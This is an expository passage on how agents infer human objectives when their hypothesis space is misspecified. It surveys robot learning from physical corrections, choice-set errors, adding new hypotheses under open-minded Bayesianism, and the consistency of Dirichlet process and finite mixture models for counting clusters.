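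On the fourth view, the agent should check how well its best hypothesis explains what a person did. Designers will always leave something out, whether they write a list, a base measure or a number statement, and so will any program that approximates a universal prior. The main advantage of the check is that the agent can do it without knowing what is missing. An assistant with no concept of noise can't consider the hypothesis that the resident wants quiet, but it can notice that neither tidiness nor hunger accounts for the resident's behaviour, and become less sure of both. Designers who prefer one of the other three views can add the same check.

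### A push that the robot misreads

In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) developed a version of this check for a robot arm that people correct by pushing it. The robot represents a person's objective as a cost, a weighted sum of features such as the arm's distance from the table. Suppose someone pushes the arm away because it is too close to her body, but the robot has no feature for distance from people. Her push also lowers the arm slightly. An ordinary learner infers that she wants the arm nearer the table and keeps it low for the rest of the movement.

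The ordinary learner changes its weights θ according to the rule

$$\theta' = \theta - \alpha\,\Delta\Phi$$

Here ΔΦ is how much the push changes each feature's total along the path, and α is the learning step size. Any change in a known feature's total changes that feature's weight, whatever the reason for the push.

Bobu and colleagues noticed that a push with some other purpose is usually an inefficient way to change the features that the robot knows. Someone who wants the arm lower will push down, whereas someone who pushes mostly sideways probably has another reason. The robot therefore calculates $u^*$, the smallest push that would have had the same effect on its known features, and compares it with the actual push $u$:

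$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\left(\lVert u\rVert^2 - \lVert u^*\rVert^2\right)}$$

The estimate $\hat\beta$ measures how reliably the person seems to be pursuing something the robot can represent, much like η in the Boltzmann-rational model. Here $k$ is the dimension of the action, which is seven for an arm with seven joints. If the actual push has a squared size of 10 and the most efficient one has 9, $\hat\beta$ is 3.5. If the most efficient push instead has a squared size of 1, $\hat\beta$ falls to 0.39.

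The robot converts this estimate into a probability $p$ that the push concerned a known feature, using earlier pushes whose purpose the researchers knew. It then reduces the learning step by a factor $w$:

$$\theta' = \theta - \alpha\,w\,\Delta\Phi, \qquad w = \frac{p\,e^{-\theta'^{\top}\Delta\Phi}}{p\,e^{-\theta'^{\top}\Delta\Phi} + (1-p)\,N(\Delta\Phi)}$$

$N$ is a bell curve centred on no change, and it describes the side effects of a push made for some other purpose. When $p$ is 1, $w$ is also 1 and the robot learns as usual. When $p$ is 0, the weights don't change. Because θ′ appears on both sides of the equation, the robot has to solve it numerically.

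### Testing the method with people

To calibrate the method, Bobu and colleagues asked twelve people to push a robot arm carrying a cup. Each person tried to change the cup's distance from the table, its distance from their body, or its angle. The researchers then calculated $\hat\beta$ as though the robot knew only some of these features. The estimates were significantly higher when the robot knew the feature the person wanted to change (p = 0.0017). When it didn't, the estimates were close to zero, but the pushes still changed the known features enough to mislead an ordinary learner.

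In the main study, twelve participants taught the robot with both learning rules, without knowing how either worked. The robot carried the cup too high in two tasks and at the wrong angle in two others. Within each pair, the robot had the relevant feature in one task and lacked it in the other. Participants saw the correct path beforehand, so they all taught the same objective.

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, report the results in more detail. Regret is the difference in features between the path the robot took and the one that the true objective would have produced:

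| Measure | Robot has the feature | Robot lacks the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Regret | No significant difference (p = 0.9991) | Lower with the reduced step (p = 0.001) |
| Total movement of the weights | No significant difference (p = 0.158) | Less with the reduced step (p = 0.0025) |

Participants also reported less unintended learning with the new rule (p = 0.0046), but they didn't rate the robot significantly better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted. This makes sense because the rule only prevents the robot from learning the wrong thing. A robot with no feature for the cup's angle stopped drawing conclusions about the cup's height, but still didn't learn to hold it upright. The test was also favourable, since the calibration had used the same arm and features. In a kitchen, the assistant would have to judge actions whose purposes nobody had labelled.

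### What low confidence can mean

The 2020 paper extends the method to complete demonstrations, in which a person guides the arm along its whole path. The robot assigns a joint probability to every combination of 19 sets of weights and nine values of β, from 0.01 to 100. When β is near zero, every objective predicts nearly random behaviour, so the demonstration barely moves the robot's beliefs about the weights from the prior. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot with low confidence in every objective could stop and ask for clarification, or ignore the input.

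Twelve people demonstrated how to move a cup from a shelf to a table. The robot's features were the efficiency of the movement and the distances from the table and from a laptop. The results were what the method should produce. When participants tried to protect the laptop, ten of the twelve demonstrations led to high confidence in the right objective. When they kept the cup away from their own bodies, a distance the robot had no feature for, its probabilities were concentrated at the lowest values of β and spread almost evenly over the objectives.

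Two further cases were less encouraging. In the first, the paths began from a different position, and some that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop. The robot became highly confident that these participants wanted to protect the laptop, though none did. In the second, participants tried to keep the cup close to the table, and the robot had a feature for distance from the table. Its formula added up the cup's height over the whole path, so the best path went straight down to the table and stayed there. Most people lowered the cup gradually, and the robot was uncertain of their objective after a single demonstration but identified it from all twelve together.

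The kitchen assistant would have trouble telling a missing objective from an unreliable person, because a careless resident who wants a tidy kitchen fits the record as well as a careful one who wants quiet. Suppose the assistant estimates η instead of fixing it at 1. With η at 0.42, a resident who wants a tidy kitchen washes up on 70% of evenings, which is the observed rate. No value of η makes a resident who wants an early dinner wash up more than half the time. If the assistant gives each objective its best-fitting η, the odds for tidiness over an early dinner are about 5 to 1 after twenty evenings and 60 to 1 after fifty. These odds are far less extreme than a million to one, but the assistant is still moving towards the wrong objective.

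Bobu and colleagues consider this confusion perhaps the biggest limitation of their method. It gets worse as the hypothesis space becomes more expressive, because some wrong hypothesis is more likely to fit, as the mix of tidiness and dinner did. A model that can add clusters might also add some to fit behavior it can't otherwise explain. Bobu and colleagues suggest collecting a larger and more varied set of observations, since a single wrong hypothesis is less likely to explain all of them. For example, if the resident washes up whenever the baby is asleep and cooks whenever the baby is awake, carelessness is a poor explanation. But the assistant can only find this pattern if it records when the baby is asleep.

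The assistant may also be wrong about what the resident could have done. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because she didn't notice the cheaper ones. A robot that assumes she considered both will infer that she likes flashy packaging and paying more. Similarly, a resident who washes up by hand might prefer to, or the dishwasher might be broken.

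Freedman and colleagues simulated people crossing grids with lava, and gave the robot a wrong set of the options those people had. The median loss was zero for every type of error tested, so the mistake often didn't change what the robot did. The worst losses came when the best option was unavailable to the person, and the person and the robot's model each had options the other lacked. These losses could be ten times the maximum for similar types of error. In the most extreme case, the person's choice is the worst, under the true reward function, of the options the robot thinks they had, so the robot's belief shifts towards the opposite reward.

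In another of their tests, the simulated person considered only paths that ended at the goal, while the robot assumed the person had also considered stopping elsewhere. The robot was less certain than it would have been with the right set of options, and it performed badly. Its hypothesis space included the true reward function, so adding objectives would not have corrected the error. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a missing objective from a wrong model of how people choose.

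### Generating new candidates

If an objective really is missing, the agent needs some way to come up with it. One approach is to generate goals from the current scene and then filter them by Bayes' rule, as the lettered-blocks model of Tan and colleagues does. It gives each newly proposed word $g$ the weight

$$\text{weight}(g) = \frac{P(g, \text{actions so far})}{Q(g \mid \text{current scene})}$$

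$Q$ is the probability that the proposer suggests the word. Dividing by $Q$ prevents a word from gaining weight just because the proposer suggests it often. If someone stacks an "i" on "nk", the proposer may suggest "pink". If the person then puts a "t" on top of the "p", "pink" loses most of its weight, because someone spelling "pink" would have used the "p".

Tan and colleagues compared the model with 100 people, who each watched eight of sixteen scenarios and could guess any English word of three to eight letters. They measured how much each model's guesses overlapped with the average human guesses, on a scale from 0 to 1:

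| Method | Overlap with human guesses |
|---|---|
| Proposals filtered by Bayesian inference | 0.33–0.36 |
| Exact inference over all 145–807 possible words | 0.31 |
| Proposals without filtering | 0.30–0.32 |
| One half of the participants against the other | 0.44 |

The version that kept only two hypotheses at a time matched people most closely. That is evidence about how people guess, but it isn't a good reason to build an assistant this way, because the version with ten hypotheses gave the true word a higher average probability (18%, compared with 15%).

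*Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (Fu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar method to a robot arm that people steer with a joystick. A language model suggests goals, such as "open the oven", from a description of the scene. The robot treats each goal as a particle, or weighted hypothesis, and updates the weights as the person moves the joystick. The language model keeps suggesting new goals as the scene changes.

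To determine when it has enough suggestions, the system uses an estimator named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing:

$$\hat C = 1 - \frac{f_1}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of suggestions and $f_1$ is the number of goals that the language model has suggested exactly once. The system stops when $\hat C$ reaches 0.95, for example when only two of forty suggestions were made just once, and it then discards goals suggested only once. But $\hat C$ estimates the probability that the language model's next suggestion will be one it has already made, not the probability that the person's goal is on the list. If the model keeps suggesting the same five goals and never suggests moving a hot pan out of a child's reach, $\hat C$ will be 1. Discarding rare suggestions may also remove the goals that an open-ended system needs.

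Fu and colleagues have a separate safeguard for goals that are not on the list. The robot compares the joystick's direction with the direction it would take for each goal. If the two differ by more than 90 degrees for every goal, the robot leaves the person in full control, and the language model takes the mismatch into account in its next suggestions. Even when a goal fits, the robot helps only once that goal's weight exceeds 0.8, and then contributes only 10% of the movement. This is a sensible precaution, but the robot will miss an unlisted goal that lies in roughly the same direction as a listed one, such as a mug behind a sponge.

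Twelve people tested the system on household tasks in three scenes. In the two scenes for which the robot had suitable skills, they succeeded more often with it than with two other assistance systems, CASPER and SAPS. In the third scene the robot started with no suitable skills, but participants completed every task by their third attempt, compared with about 67% with SAPS. However, they repeated that scene only with the new system, so practice may explain some of the difference. Participants were about as fast and successful when they steered the arm without assistance, but they spent less time using the joystick with the new system, and eleven of the twelve preferred it.

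A robot can also generate hypotheses about the world while keeping its goal fixed. *Hypothesis-driven Model Expansion under Uncertainty for Open-World Robot Planning* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes HUME, a system for instructions such as "deliver a zero-sugar drink to the table". A language model might generate the hypotheses that there is a drink in the fridge and that it contains no sugar. HUME marks each hypothesis as unknown and plans actions to check it, such as opening the fridge and reading the label. To encourage checking, it penalizes actions ten times as heavily when they involve an object with a hypothesis still unverified. When a robot using HUME had to set a microwave to 40 seconds, it guessed that one button added ten seconds, pressed it, saw that it added five, and changed its plan.

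Xiao and colleagues tested the approach on eight tasks in five simulated houses and on five tasks in a real home. Planners that checked their hypotheses did better than planners that assumed their hypotheses were true. For example, one planner that didn't check put away the first remote control it found, although the instruction was to put away the one with a red button. But the instruction has to name any missing concept that matters to the goal. HUME can find out which drink has no sugar, but it would never infer that the person also wants the robot to be quiet.

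Using this approach for objectives would require some way to check them. A robot can't inspect a person's wish directly, as it can the inside of a fridge, but it can ask. The answer will be informative if the person understands the question and has a settled preference. The right objective also has to be among the candidates, and GOOD's ranking test showed how much accuracy an agent can lose when that isn't guaranteed.

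### Giving a new hypothesis a probability

Suppose the designers add noise as a feature after twenty evenings, so the assistant can consider the wish for quiet. Bayes' rule doesn't determine how probable this new objective should be, because it only updates hypotheses that already have a probability. The philosopher Abner Shimony proposed reserving some probability from the start for a catch-all hypothesis, which covers everything nobody has listed.

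*New Theory about Old Evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2016) turned this idea into a formal theory called open-minded Bayesianism. When someone proposes a new hypothesis, it takes part of the catch-all's probability and the rest stays in a smaller catch-all. The probabilities of the old hypotheses keep the same ratios to one another. In 2013, the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø had arrived at a similar rule, which they called reverse Bayesianism, by studying how choices should change when a person discovers new options or outcomes. Their rule preserves the ratios among existing possibilities when new ones are added, just as ordinary Bayesian updating on a certain fact preserves the ratios among the possibilities that it doesn't rule out.

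For example, suppose the assistant began with a probability of 45% for tidiness, 45% for an early dinner and 10% for the catch-all. The designers give the wish for quiet half of the catch-all's share and then apply the evidence from all twenty evenings, as though they had listed it from the beginning. Quiet makes the record of fourteen evenings of washing up and six of cooking about ten times as probable as tidiness does:

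| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood relative to tidiness | Share among the three named objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy kitchen | 45% | 1 | 47% |
| Early dinner | 45% | 0.003 | 0.2% |
| Quiet | 5% | 10 | 53% |
| Remaining catch-all | 5% | Unknown | – |

Quiet is now slightly more probable than tidiness, and the odds for tidiness over dinner are still about 300 to 1. After fifty evenings in the same proportion, the odds for quiet over tidiness would be about 37 to 1. An agent that discovers a good hypothesis late can therefore recover quickly if it has kept the old evidence.

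### When a discovery changes the old odds

The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson object that the old ratios shouldn't always stay the same. Becoming aware of a new possibility can change how a person interprets existing evidence, and so change the relative probability of the old hypotheses.

The kitchen assistant's odds of 300 to 1 against dinner depend on the assumption that a hungry resident washes up on only 27% of evenings. Once the assistant takes noise into account, it may predict that a hungry resident would put off frying while the baby is asleep. Suppose the baby is asleep on two thirds of evenings, and a hungry resident washes up on 90% of those and 27% of the rest. A hungry resident would then wash up on 69% of evenings overall, which is very close to what the assistant observed. If the prediction for a tidy resident doesn't change, the same twenty evenings now favour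 dinner over tidiness by about 10 to 1. A rule that preserved the old ratio would leave the assistant confident in the wrong one of its two original objectives.

A defender of reverse Bayesianism can reply that the assistant has changed its hypothesis. The original hypothesis was that the resident wants an early dinner and pays no attention to noise, and its odds against the tidiness hypothesis are unchanged. This reply saves the rule but makes it much less useful, because the assistant still needs to know how probable it is that the resident wants an early dinner and does pay attention to noise. It can't get that from the ratio between the original hypotheses. The problem is likely to be common for objectives, because people want several things at once and a newly discovered wish often affects how they pursue the others.

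### What the agent loses when it revises its hypotheses

The remaining catch-all has no figure in the table because nobody can calculate its likelihood. Evidence can count for or against a hypothesis only if the hypothesis predicts something, and "something else" doesn't predict how often the resident will wash up. If the catch-all contains only objectives that rule out the observed behaviour, its posterior is zero. If it contains one that predicts the exact sequence of twenty evenings, its 5% prior could become a posterior of more than 99.99%. Wenmackers and Romeijn represent the catch-all with sets of probabilities instead of a single number. This avoids false precision, but an agent that plans by expected reward then needs another rule to decide what to do.

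Adding hypotheses midway also removes the usual guarantee that beliefs will converge on the truth. *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (2021) shows that Wenmackers and Romeijn's theory doesn't preserve this guarantee, even if the true hypothesis is eventually considered. The problem is that false hypotheses that fit past evidence too closely can be added endlessly. For example, someone could propose that the resident has a schedule that exactly matches the last twenty evenings. With a prior of 1%, this hypothesis would beat quiet by about 40,000 to 1. It might fail on the following evening, but by then someone could have proposed another schedule that matches all twenty-one.

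A universal prior addresses this problem. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* points out that a newly proposed hypothesis already has a prior, set by its program length, so the agent can apply all the old evidence to it. A program that stores a typical record of fourteen evenings of washing up and six of cooking needs about 18 bits for the record alone. This lowers its prior by a factor of roughly 250,000, which approximately cancels the advantage of a perfect fit. A practical agent could apply the same penalty to its own new hypotheses, though the length of each one would depend on the language the designers wrote it in.

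*On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* proposes a different remedy. It restores a version of the guarantee by limiting the priors of new hypotheses and giving them no credit for old evidence. Each new hypothesis is assumed to have predicted the past exactly as well as the agent's beliefs did, so a schedule invented to match the last twenty evenings gains nothing from matching them. But a good hypothesis gains nothing from past evidence either. If quiet enters with a probability of 5% and tidiness has almost all the rest, the assistant will need about 25 more evenings, on average, before it considers quiet as probable as tidiness.

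## Can the number of objectives be learned?

In the first two views, an agent can infer the number of objectives. A Dirichlet process mixture gives a posterior for the number of clusters in the records, and a BLOG number statement puts a prior on how many goals exist. With enough evidence, the posterior under either model should concentrate on the true number if certain conditions hold. Statisticians have worked out these conditions, mostly for Gaussian mixtures, and they are strict.

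### Predictions, shares and counts

Suppose one resident's reward function accounts for 60% of the evenings in the kitchen records and another's accounts for the other 40%. The assistant could try to learn the distribution of the data, which is how often each sequence of choices occurs; the mixing distribution, which lists the reward functions and the share of evenings each accounts for; or the number of reward functions.

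An estimate can get the predicted probabilities and the mixing distribution almost exactly right and still get the number of objectives wrong. Suppose 60% of people have one reward function and 40% have another, but the assistant gives 60% to the first, 39.9% to the second and 0.1% to a third that nobody has. None of its predicted probabilities is off by more than 0.1 percentage points. Statisticians often measure errors in a mixing distribution by the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that weight has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Here only a thousandth of the weight has to move. But the assistant counts three reward functions when there are two, and reducing the third share wouldn't correct the count unless it reached zero.

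Alamichel, Bystrova and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian mixture models (in)consistency for the number of clusters*, collected the known results for data that really come from a finite mixture of the kind the model assumes:

| What the model estimates | Fixed number of components, set too high | Dirichlet process | Prior on a finite number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution of the data | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
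| Mixing distribution | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| Number of components | Inconsistent unless corrected | Inconsistent unless corrected | Consistent |

A Dirichlet process mixture always has infinitely many components. Researchers who want a finite number instead count the clusters, which are the components that have produced at least one observation.

### Why small extra clusters cost so little

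*A Simple Example of Dirichlet Process Mixture Inconsistency* (Miller and Harrison, 2013) gives the clearest example of failure. The data are numbers drawn from a single bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, so the correct number of clusters is one. The model is a Dirichlet process mixture of bell curves with variance 1, with α fixed at 1 and a base measure that draws each curve's mean from the same distribution as the data. The paper proves that the posterior probability of one cluster goes to zero as the data accumulate.

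Under the restaurant rule with α = 1, all $n$ observations share a cluster with probability $1/n$. The probability that exactly one observation is alone while the rest share a cluster is $1/(n-1)$, because there are $n$ ways to choose the lone observation. The prior therefore gives the two arrangements almost the same probability, whether $n$ is a hundred or a million.

The likelihood barely distinguishes between them either. In a large shared cluster, the mean is known to be close to 0, so an observation $x$ follows a bell curve with variance 1. Alone, it follows one with variance 2, because its cluster's mean is unknown. The ratio of the two densities is

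$$\frac{N(x \mid 0,2)}{N(x \mid 0,1)} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\,e^{x^2/4}$$

This is 0.71 when $x$ is 0 and 1.9 when $x$ is 2, and its average over the true distribution is exactly 1. With a lot of data, the arrangements with one stray are together about as probable as the single cluster, and that alone keeps the probability of the correct answer below about 50%.

Larger groups of stray observations lower the probability of one cluster further. Arrangements that split off two observations together add about 1/2 to the odds against one cluster, those that split off three add about 1/3, and so on. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... has no upper limit, so the probability of one cluster must eventually approach zero. The decline is slow, because the sum needs 83 terms to pass 5 and more than 12,000 to pass 10.

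A companion paper, *Inconsistency of Pitman-Yor Process Mixtures for the Number of Components* (Miller and Harrison, 2013), covers Pitman–Yor processes, most standard component shapes and any true number of components. This more general result is a little weaker, because the posterior probability of the true number doesn't approach one but need not go to zero.

Miller and Harrison attribute the extra clusters to the way a Dirichlet process divides observations among a given number of clusters, rather than to the prior on the number of clusters, which favours larger numbers as data accumulate. If there are two clusters, the prior probability of sizes $a$ and $b$ is proportional to $1/(ab)$. For a hundred evenings, that gives a 20% chance that one cluster contains a single evening and a 0.4% chance of an even split. In their simulation with four true components, a typical sample from the posterior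 had four large clusters and two tiny ones.

They attribute this to misuse of Dirichlet processes rather than a defect in them, since these models are excellent at estimating the distribution of the data. But researchers do use them to count. Biologists have applied one to genetic samples from 216 impalas to infer how many populations the animals came from, which matters for conservation.

### Learning α from the data

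The theorems above hold α fixed, whereas most users put a prior on it. Ascolani, Lijoi and colleagues (2022), in *Clustering consistency with Dirichlet process mixtures*, showed that this can make the count consistent. If $K_n$ is the number of clusters among $n$ observations, they split the posterior odds of $t+s$ clusters against $t$ clusters into two factors:

$$\frac{P(K_n = t+s \mid \text{data})}{P(K_n = t \mid \text{data})} = E(\alpha^s \mid K_n = t)\times R$$

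$R$ depends on the observations but not on α. When α is fixed, the first factor is $\alpha^s$, which does not shrink as $n$ grows, so it can't offset the extent to which $R$ favors small extra clusters. When α has a prior, the first factor falls roughly like $1/(\log n)^s$, which in some cases is fast enough to drive the odds of extra clusters to zero.

The proof assumes that the model uses the true component shape and that this shape has limited width, as with uniform distributions or bell curves with the tails cut off. If there are several components, they must also be far enough apart that they don't overlap. A fixed α still fails on the same data. The prior on α must also meet certain conditions. A uniform prior on any bounded interval starting at zero qualifies, but in one worked example an exponential prior qualifies only if its mean is at most about 0.026. These conditions are sufficient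 for consistency but may not be necessary.

The count becomes consistent only because the posterior for α concentrates near zero as evenings accumulate. If α has an exponential prior with mean 1 and all the evenings so far belong to one cluster, the posterior mean of α is about 0.17 after 100 evenings and 0.09 after 10,000. The probability that the next evening starts a new cluster is roughly α divided by the number of evenings, so after 10,000 evenings it is about a tenth of what it would be with α fixed at 1. The assistant gets the number of past objectives right by becoming more confident that no new ones will appear, which is a questionable trade-off for a household where people move in and have children.

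### Ignoring the small clusters

Another reply is that the extra clusters hardly matter because they contain a shrinking share of the data. Ascolani (2026), in *Posterior concentration and adaptation of the mixing measure in Dirichlet process mixtures*, returned to a fixed α and calculated that share. The analysis assumes that the data come from $K$ components of a known smooth shape, such as bell curves, that differ only in location. If α is large enough, the number of clusters grows like α log $n$, as it does under the prior. But for any α, the share of observations outside the $K$ largest clusters shrinks almost as fast as $1/\sqrt{n}$. With ten times as much data, the model adds about 2.3α clusters, but the share of observations in all the extra clusters falls to roughly a third of what it was.

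Ascolani describes this as a phase transition. The data determine the mixing distribution down to shares of about $1/\sqrt{n}$, and the prior determines anything finer. The number of clusters depends on those finer details, so it mostly reflects the designer's choice of α. For most purposes this is a convincing defence of Dirichlet processes, because it shows the model finds each true component and gives it nearly the right share. It also means the number of clusters shouldn't be treated as a finding about the household.

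A designer who needs the number of objectives can remove the small clusters after fitting the model. Alamichel and colleagues showed that an algorithm first designed for Dirichlet processes, which merges and discards surplus components, also gives a consistent count for Pitman–Yor mixtures and for models with too many components. The algorithm's threshold is hard to set because, in the proof, it depends on how quickly the estimated mixing distribution approaches the true one, and that rate varies by model.

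### A prior on a finite number

Miller and Harrison recommend the more direct approach of drawing a finite number of components from a prior that gives every positive whole number some probability, then drawing their shares and parameters. A BLOG number statement works in much the same way. The statistician Agostino Nobile showed in 1994 that a mixture with such a prior is consistent for the number of components under general conditions, and Miller and Harrison found that sampling from it is about as easy as sampling from a Dirichlet process mixture.

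It succeeds because it gives stray clusters a low prior probability. A common prior makes every split of the shares between two components equally likely. If 100 evenings form two clusters, the prior chance that one of them contains a single evening is then about 2%, compared with 20% under the Dirichlet process. For 10,000 evenings, it is 0.02%, compared with 10%. As the records grow, the model therefore needs stronger evidence to give one odd evening its own objective.

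The second view provides the better tool for counting objectives if their number is finite and we have an exactly right model of how a person with each objective behaves, but nobody has such a model.

### Components of the wrong shape

Cai, Campbell and Broderick (2020), in *Finite Mixture Models Do Not Reliably Learn the Number of Components*, studied what happens when the component shapes are slightly wrong. They proved that, for every finite number $k$,

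$$P(k \text{ components} \mid \text{data}) \to 0$$

The posterior doesn't settle on a wrong number. It keeps moving to larger ones.

The theorem assumes that the true distribution isn't a finite mixture of the model's components, but that such mixtures can approximate it as closely as desired. It also assumes that similar parameters give similar components and that different mixtures give different distributions. Some families of components fail this last condition, but normal distributions satisfy it.

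The proof uses Schwartz's theorem, which implies that the posterior concentrates on mixtures whose distribution is very close to the true one. Mixtures with at most $k$ components can't get arbitrarily close to the true distribution, so some neighbourhood of it contains none of them. Once the posterior has concentrated inside that neighbourhood, it gives almost no probability to $k$ or fewer components. This holds for every $k$, so the inferred number of components grows without limit as data accumulate. The assistant with two listed objectives had a closest hypothesis, on which its posterior could concentrate, but here there is no closest mixture, because adding components can always bring the model closer.

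Capping the number of components doesn't solve the problem. If the prior allows at most twenty, the posterior typically concentrates on twenty, so the designer's choice of cap determines the answer.

Cai and colleagues fitted mixtures of bell curves to simulated datasets of up to 10,000 observations. When the data came from one or two bell curves, the posterior gave the right number of components. When they came from one or two Laplace distributions, which have a sharper peak and heavier tails, the number kept rising with more data. When 99% of the data came from two bell curves and 1% from a Laplace distribution in a separate location, one extra component would have been reasonable, but the number again kept rising.

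They then analyzed gene expression in about 3,000 cells from mouse brains and 203 samples of human lung tissue. The posterior matched the known number of groups when they used a small part of the data, such as 100 of the mouse cells, but moved to higher numbers as they added more. Two researchers, one with 100 cells and one with 3,000, would therefore confidently report different numbers of groups.

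### How large the error is in practice

A theorem about unlimited data doesn't establish how large the error is with a few thousand observations. Chaumeny, van der Molen Moris and colleagues (2022) measured this error in *Bayesian nonparametric mixture inconsistency for the number of components*. To do so, they also had to reduce the thousands of different groupings a sampler produces to a single one.

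Averaging the cluster labels doesn't work because the labels are arbitrary. If three evenings have the labels 1, 1, 2 in one sample and 2, 2, 1 in the next, the grouping is the same. Statisticians call this label switching. The pairwise frequencies that Zuccato and colleagues used avoid the problem because they don't depend on the labels. Researchers usually choose the grouping that minimizes some measure of average disagreement with the samples.

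Chaumeny and colleagues generated 50 datasets of 10,000 observations from four bell-shaped clusters, one of which supplied only 1% of the data. A Dirichlet process mixture with a prior on α tended to produce somewhat more than four clusters. But summarising the posterior samples with a measure called variation of information gave four clusters in all 50 datasets. Small extra clusters appear in some samples but not others, so a good summary leaves them out. A bad summary can add clusters instead, and another popular method returned 161 for one dataset.

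The next model assumed that the variables within each cluster were uncorrelated, which was false for one of the four clusters. The same summary now gave seven clusters in most datasets, because the model covered the correlated cluster with several uncorrelated ones. No summary removed the extra clusters, because they were large and appeared in every sample.

The mouse data showed the same pattern. The researchers kept the ten most variable genes and treated the seven known cell types as the truth:

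| Result on the mouse data | Prior on a finite number | Dirichlet process |
|---|---|---|
| Most probable number, correlations allowed | 8 | 8 |
| Most probable number, correlations ruled out | 16 | 18 |
| Variation of information, correlations allowed | 9 | 8 |
| Variation of information, correlations ruled out | 14 | 15 |
| Binder's loss, correlations allowed | 30 | 36 |
| Binder's loss, correlations ruled out | 59 | 55 |

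The last four rows use the same search method with two different measures of disagreement. The choice between a Dirichlet process and a finite prior, which the consistency theorems are mostly about, made much less difference than the component shape or the summary. A designer with a few thousand demonstrations would therefore probably gain more from a better model of behaviour than from a better prior on the number of objectives. Chaumeny and colleagues suggest that wrong component shapes mostly split true clusters into pieces, so people can still interpret the results.

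### Asking for a coarser answer

If a model is only approximately right, it may be a mistake to fit every detail of the data. In *Robust Bayesian Inference via Coarsening* (Miller and Dunson, 2015), the posterior conditions on the model generating data close to what was observed, instead of exactly that data. When the measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a simple approximation is to raise the likelihood to a power:

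$$\text{posterior} \propto \text{prior} \times \text{likelihood}^{\,1/(1+n/c)}$$

The number $c$ sets the tolerance. The data count as at most about $c$ observations, so if $c$ is 100, 10,000 evenings count as 99. To tolerate an error of about two percentage points when testing whether a coin is fair, a designer would set $c$ to 1,250. If the coin comes up heads 51% of the time, the ordinary posterior eventually rejects fairness, but the coarsened one doesn't.

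Miller and Dunson drew data from two lopsided distributions and fitted a mixture of bell curves. The ordinary posterior kept adding components as the data grew to 10,000 observations. With $c$ at 100, the coarsened posterior still favoured two. On the velocities of 4,215 galaxies, values of $c$ between 100 and 500 gave three or four groups, roughly what a person would pick out from a graph, and larger values gave more. The number of groups therefore depends on the chosen level of detail, as it did for the players in Choi and Kim's *Mario Bros* test.

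The designer has to choose $c$, and Miller and Dunson had no way to infer it from the data. A low value leaves the posterior more uncertain than necessary. Li and Huggins (2024), in *Structurally Aware Robust Model Selection for Mixtures*, point out that finding a suitable value can require running a slow sampler dozens of times. They also found that coarsening fails when some components fit much worse than others, because a single tolerance covers the whole mixture and the model still splits the component that fits worst.

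Their alternative applies a tolerance to each component separately. For each candidate number $K$, it fits a mixture and calculates

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} n_k \max(0, \hat D_k - \rho) + \lambda K$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of observations in cluster $k$, $\hat D_k$ is how far they are from the shape the model assumes, and ρ is the amount of misfit allowed. The term $\lambda K$ penalises extra components. The method chooses the $K$ with the lowest total, and in Li and Huggins's simulations it found both lopsided components even when one was much more lopsided than the other. It still needs a value for ρ, which they suggest estimating from a small amount of labelled data. In the kitchen, the labels could come from residents who say what they were trying to do on a few evenings.

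### Wishes that come up only once or twice

All of these results assume that each component keeps producing observations, so that its cluster grows in proportion to the number of records. But many wishes produce only a few observations. A guest might ask for the window to be closed on two nights and never visit again. Similarly, most papers in CiteSeer receive only a few citations, however large the index becomes.

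Statisticians call this microclustering, meaning that the largest cluster's share of the data shrinks to zero as the data grow. It is impossible in a Dirichlet process, or in any other model where the order of observations doesn't matter and a small dataset is distributed like a random part of a larger one. In such models, each observation either stays alone forever or belongs to a cluster that eventually holds a fixed share of the data. Microclustering models usually lack the second property. They specify a distribution for the sizes of clusters in a dataset of a given size, and the model for 100 requests isn't the model for 200 requests with half of them missing. That is acceptable for a finished database but awkward for an assistant that updates every evening, because its beliefs can depend on how many requests it expects to receive in total.

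When clusters are small, the number of objectives grows with the number of requests, so the assistant can't gradually learn it as a fixed quantity. If each wish produces two requests on average, 1,000 requests express about 500 wishes and 2,000 express about 1,000. The assistant can learn how often wishes recur and so predict how many new ones to expect. But it will never see more than a couple of requests for most wishes, so more data won't make it certain which requests belong together.

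### From bell curves to reward functions

None of these theorems is about IRL, so their conditions have to be checked one at a time.

The consistency proofs assume independent observations. If each evening is one observation, knowing whose objective lay behind Monday's choices must not help predict Tuesday's. Shift work violates this assumption, as does an assistant whose help changes how residents behave. The negative results, which give reasons to doubt an inferred count, carry over to households more easily because they rest on weaker assumptions. Miller and Harrison note that their general theorem requires much less than independent data from a finite mixture, and their simplest example requires only an average that converges.

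Their theorem also covers any model with discrete outcomes, a continuous base measure and at least one outcome that is possible under every component. Choi and Kim's model appears to meet these conditions when α is fixed, because a Boltzmann-rational person has some chance of taking any available action under any reward function. If so, its posterior wouldn't concentrate on the true number of reward functions even if people were exactly Boltzmann-rational.

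Learning the number of objectives also requires that different mixtures predict different data. Suppose the assistant sees one choice per evening, made 60% of the time by someone who wants a tidy kitchen and 40% of the time by someone who wants an early dinner. With the probabilities from the first kitchen example, the assistant sees someone wash up on 64% of evenings. A single resident with a mild preference for tidiness would wash up equally often, so the assistant cannot learn that there are two people, however many evenings it observes.

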